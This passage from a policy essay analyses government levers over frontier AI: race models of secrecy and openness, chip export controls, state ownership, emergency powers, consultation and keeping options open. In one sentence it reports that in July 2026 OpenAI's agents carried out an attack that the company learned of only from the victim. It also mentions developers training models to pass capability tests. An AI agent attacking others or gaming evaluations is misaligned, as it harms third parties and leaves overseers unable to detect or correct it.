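In both cases, it is safest for the teams to know neither capability. In the first case, but not the second, it is safer for each team to know only its own capability than for everyone to know both. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak. When everyone knows both capabilities, two strong teams also take risks if their capabilities are close, but a team with a large lead can be careful.

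In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck to the model. A state's chance of winning depends on the difference in scores and on how "decisive" the race is. A state that scores 0.1 higher than its rival has a 52% chance of winning at a decisiveness of 1, 65% at 6 and 99% at 50. The original formula for the leader's safety is the extreme case in which luck doesn't matter.

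When the model includes luck, openness is safer than secrecy unless the race is highly decisive. In one simulation with enmity at 0.9, openness became more dangerous than secrecy only when decisiveness exceeded about 6. While nobody knows which methods will work, a state gains little by cutting corners on safety, so both states stay careful.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet Union boasted of missiles it did not have, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviets could have hundreds by 1959. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and had discovered that the Soviet Union had four. A mistaken belief that China is about to overtake American developers could have a similar effect.

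They also considered races in which the loser can cause a disaster too, for example in a failed test. Both states then take fewer precautions, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own care.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version of that work found that a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. If so, using denial to widen the lead over a bitter rival could be dangerous even if enmity didn't change. These results come from mathematical models, and the historical cases only illustrate them, but they are a reason not to assume that a longer lead always improves safety.

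### Chip controls and the Shenzhen summit

BIS issued its data-centre rule three days before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. A day after the rule came out, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, saying the rule departed from the two leaders' consensus, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The leaders still met and, by the Chinese account, promised more cooperation on AI. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* points out that this account did not mention chips.

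China has not yet retaliated. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, said Beijing was being patient while the United States decided what to do, and that its response would depend on the harm to Chinese companies, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, so it is too early to say that the rule did no damage.

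Pressure may even have helped the talks. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero argues that China has to negotiate with Trump's team to stop a spiral of new controls. But a control is useful in a negotiation only if the other side can earn its removal. CNA reports that Trump suggested China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. That offer depends on the age of the chips, so it gives China no reason to change its behaviour.

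Conversely, hopes for an agreement can weaken denial. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, the company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Commerce Department answered that it had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (Wang, 2026) reports that the new rule leaves Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards. He could use that discretion to ease tension before a summit, but this would also benefit smugglers.

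### Secret projects are hard to inspect

Secrecy protects a project from theft and may make a race less intense, but it stops other states from checking whether promises are being kept. Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach.

South Africa's nuclear programme shows both effects. From 1971 the country developed nuclear weapons in secret and refused international inspections of its reactors. The United States was suspicious and stopped exporting nuclear fuel to it, but South Africa still assembled its first weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that its rivals did not know how far behind they were, so they did not race to catch up. But if South Africa had promised to stop in 1980, nobody could have verified that it had. After it dismantled the weapons and joined the non-proliferation treaty in 1991, inspectors had to work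 through years of production records to account for its uranium.

A government that moved its best AI developers into a secret national project would face the same problem, without a material like uranium that inspectors could check. It could securely store records of what its chips had done in case it later wanted an agreement.

Barnett and Scher point out that deterrence through threats of sabotage would require AI projects to be secure enough to keep out terrorists, yet open enough for rival states to see their progress and interfere with it. Better protection of model weights, which almost everyone recommends, could therefore make this deterrence less stable.

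### State control and private investment

Investors pay for frontier AI because they expect to keep the profits. China's experience with its internet companies shows how quickly that expectation can change. Regulators halted Ant's stock-market listing in November 2020, then fined its affiliate Alibaba $2.8 billion and restricted other technology companies. Alibaba's shares lost about 80% of their value in two years. Ant's 2023 share buyback valued it at about $79 billion, roughly a quarter of its value at the planned listing. Pandemic lockdowns and higher interest rates also hurt Chinese technology shares, so state control does not explain the whole fall. But in February 2025 Xi met leading entrepreneurs, including Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, to reassure them about the private sector's future.

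Even a slight fear of seizure could reduce private investment by more than a large public programme adds. If it cut the four largest technology companies' planned investment for 2026 by 5%, they would spend $36 billion less, seven times the federal commitments to the Genesis Mission. A government that wants faster development should therefore state in advance when it would intervene and how it would pay. One that wants slower development might welcome the lost investment, although companies could also move the work abroad.

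### Acting fast or hearing objections first

The public can comment on the chip rule until 19 January 2027, two months after it took effect, according to National Law Review. Normally an agency publishes a draft, reads the objections and then issues the rule. BIS had a practical reason to issue the rule first, because Chinese companies could have used a two-month warning to lease more chips. Buyers of chipmaking machines stocked up while the Dutch government prepared its controls.

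The agency's delay weakens the case for haste. It promised in early 2025 to replace the earlier rule on chip exports, but restricted Nvidia chips worth billions of dollars reached data centres used by Chinese companies before it acted, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). There was time for many 60-day consultations in that period. The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was faster still, and Commerce withdrew it before any court could rule.

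Speed matters most when the people affected can defeat a measure by acting before it takes effect, for example by stockpiling, or when harm may be close. It matters much less for a reporting duty. A government that has to act before consulting can still hold a hearing soon afterwards. The comment period on the chip rule ends 29 days before existing operators need a licence, so BIS has time to correct that requirement.

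### When the regulator is also a customer or an owner

The Pentagon was Anthropic's customer when it used a security power to exclude the company over contract terms. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI wrote in April that the government appeared to be abusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies. They also point out that a government might need these powers in a real emergency, for example to keep a dangerous product out of military supply chains or force a developer to change a model.

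Winter and Bullock suggest that governments should use only AI systems that reliably refuse illegal orders, and that public tests should measure this. They do not recommend expanding emergency laws such as the Defense Production Act, because officials could also misuse the power that lets them restrain a reckless developer. A law requiring governments to use only systems that refuse illegal orders would limit officials without weakening that power, but it would depend on tests that do not yet exist and on someone independent deciding what is illegal.

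A government that owns part of a company also has a financial conflict of interest when it regulates that company. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China in return for export licences. Although the government bought no shares, it would receive $150 million for every $1 billion of sales it allowed, so the officials who judged the security risk worked for a government that would profit from approval. A legislature can reduce this conflict by giving licensing, purchasing and shareholding to separate agencies and requiring each to publish its criteria, though the agencies would still answer to the same president.

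### Levers that support each other

A register of chips would help with both export control and verification. The Senate is considering proposals to have the Commerce Department track AI chips to detect diversion, ETV Bharat reports. Inspectors under a future agreement would need much the same information. The customer records that data centres must now keep could also show who was using the machines.

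But China is unlikely to trust a tracking system the United States built to enforce a ban against it. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed location tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. A register could serve both purposes only if its technical design were open to both sides. It would also help if each state stored its own records and released them under agreed conditions.

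Winter and Bullock favour "if-then" rules, which take effect only after a specified event, such as a test showing that a model can do something dangerous. A law can set the consequence and leave the test to a technical standard, which experts can improve without a new vote in the legislature. But once a test triggers a burdensome duty, developers have more reason to train their models to pass the test.

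Domestic rules make a state's promises to other states more credible because they give officials the power to keep those promises. The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress took another 18 months to pass the law requiring American companies to cooperate. International inspectors first visited American chemical plants under the treaty in 2000. A government that already collects records from AI developers could carry out an agreement on AI much sooner.

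The race model can show why both sides need such rules. Suppose the lead is 0.2, enmity is 0.5, and the leader's law requires a safety level of at least 0.6. If the laggard has no such law, it wins with a level just under 0.4, and the chance of disaster stays at about 60%. If both have the law, the laggard cannot go below 0.6, so the leader can raise its own level to almost 0.8 and still win. The chance of disaster then falls to about 20%. This extension of the model assumes that both laws work, which verification would have to establish.

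### The levers compared

The table answers the six questions from the first section for each lever. The entries describe typical cases, and a particular measure may differ.

| Lever | How quickly it takes effect | How far it reaches | What the state must know | Legal basis | Whether the state can reverse it | How rivals may respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for developers | Months to years | Developers that work or sell in its territory | What models can do and how companies manage them | New statutes or older general laws | Yes, though repeal can be slow | Copy the rules or attract developers with weaker ones |
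| Export controls and other denial | Days to issue, years for the full effect | Worldwide, where the state controls a chokepoint | Who uses the chips | Export law, with doubts about rented computing | On paper, but the rival's new suppliers remain | Smuggle, rent, build their own or retaliate |
| Emergency orders and seizure | Hours for an order, much longer for a takeover | Companies and servers within its power | Which model is dangerous, and why | Existing statutes for orders, probably a new one for nationalisation | Orders easily, seizure with difficulty | Seek suppliers that the state cannot switch off |
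| State ownership | Months | One company at a time | What the company is worth and who controls it | The owner's consent or a new law | Yes, by selling, perhaps at a loss | Support their own companies |
| Public research funding | Years | Researchers it pays, and anyone who reads the results | Which useful work companies neglect | Budget laws | Yes, but teams break up | Use what researchers publish |
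| State-run AI projects | Years | The project's own staff and machines | How to build and protect a frontier model | Budget laws, and new powers to merge companies | Only slowly if it has replaced private competitors | Pool resources, spy or threaten sabotage |
| Acquisition for its own use | Weeks to years | Suppliers that want the contract | Which system suits the task | Purchasing law | Yes, after time to switch | Buy from suppliers they control |
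| Alliances and coalitions | Months to years | Members and their companies | What each partner can supply and will accept | Declarations, then members' own laws | Yes, but trust returns slowly | Form another group or court the members |
| Testing, reporting and information-sharing | Weeks, once testers have access | Developers that cooperate or must comply | How to test and whom to warn | Voluntary terms or statutes | Tests yes, shared secrets no | Learn from the results or hide their own |
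| Treaties and other agreements | Months for a promise, years for a treaty | The states that join | Whether the others comply | Executive agreement or ratification | Usually, after notice | Join, cheat or stay out |
| Technical standards | Months for a code, often years for a standard | Anyone who adopts them | What to measure | Voluntary until a law or contract refers to them | Yes, but old systems stay in use | Promote their own standards |

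The fastest measures often require knowledge that officials do not have. A government can halt a model in hours, but hiring people who can judge whether it should do so takes months or years. The order in which a government builds and uses its levers therefore matters.

### Which actions keep choices open

Winter and Bullock propose a strategy they call "radical optionality", in which governments avoid strict rules for now but prepare to regulate well if the need becomes clear. They argue that transformative AI, which would change society as much as the industrial revolution did, may arrive within ten years, and that nobody knows what such systems will do. They also argue that some oversight will be necessary because of the systems' military uses, and that competent institutions take years to build. The "radical" part is that they would spend almost any sum on measures that seem likely to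 help.

Their list includes developer reports, whistleblower protections, government testing, secure information-sharing, better protection of model weights, and faster and better-paid hiring. They consider the burden on companies small. The Biden administration's proposed reporting rule, for example, would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months.

Suppose a strict rule costs $10 billion a year and, once adopted, stays in force until the end of the second year. There is a 20% chance that a danger is real and will cause $100 billion of harm in the second year unless the rule is in force. The government will learn during the first year whether the danger is real. Regulating at once costs $20 billion. Waiting with a regulator ready to act costs $2 billion on average, because the government adopts the rule only if the danger is real, and then only for the second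 year. If the government waits without preparing and cannot act in time, the expected harm is $20 billion, so preparation is worth $18 billion in this example.

The result depends on the warning coming before the harm. Suppose the harm would be $1 trillion and, if the danger is real, has a 10% chance of striking in the first year. Even with a regulator ready, waiting then costs almost $22 billion on average, which is more than regulating at once costs. Supporters of early regulation can therefore accept the value of flexibility and still reject delay when the possible harm is very large. The incidents of July 2026, three months after the essay, support their concern, because OpenAI learned of its agents' attack from the victim.

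Barnett and Scher, writing a year before Winter and Bullock, consider a light-touch approach untenable. They want states to start by building an "off switch" for dangerous AI development, and argue that even people who see no need for a halt should want humanity to be able to stop. This is also an argument for keeping options open, but it requires states to do more. Winter and Bullock concentrate on domestic institutions and cooperation with allies, and they reject a treaty banning frontier development as bad policy with no realistic chance. Without some way to monitor chips, however, a government that later changed its mind would find a halt very hard to enforce.

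Waiting makes that monitoring harder. If computing power keeps growing at its recent rate of 3.3-fold a year, chips already in use will provide about 9% of the total in two years. States would have to trace that 9% retroactively if they started registering new chips now, and 30% if they started a year from now.

Other critics fear that a prepared state, with more expertise and information, may find more reasons to intervene or may use its powers against opponents. Winter and Bullock take this concern seriously but argue that testing and hiring give officials less scope for abuse than emergency powers do, provided that elected bodies supervise them. Their argument is weaker for reports and early access to models, because these can reveal commercial secrets and ways to attack computers.

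Some choices are hard to undo, such as publishing a dangerous model's weights, merging a country's leading developers or driving a rival to build its own chip factories. Winter and Bullock add the example of a proposal to override state AI laws for up to ten years before Congress had written a federal law to replace them. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so it might have taken years to fill the gap. The Senate rejected the proposal by 99 votes to one in 2025.

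Details written into a statute can also limit a state's later options. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the legislature's vote in 2024, DeepSeek reported spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model for its R1 system. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions. Agencies can adapt faster than legislatures but are less accountable to voters, so the legislature itself should set the purpose and limits of the agency's power.

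The race models suggest that governments should also agree on what information about capabilities to share, and start sharing it, before any of them believes it is about to win. While progress is uncertain, sharing can show a weak competitor that it has little to gain by cutting corners. But if two states are close and the race has become decisive, the same information can push both to take more risks.
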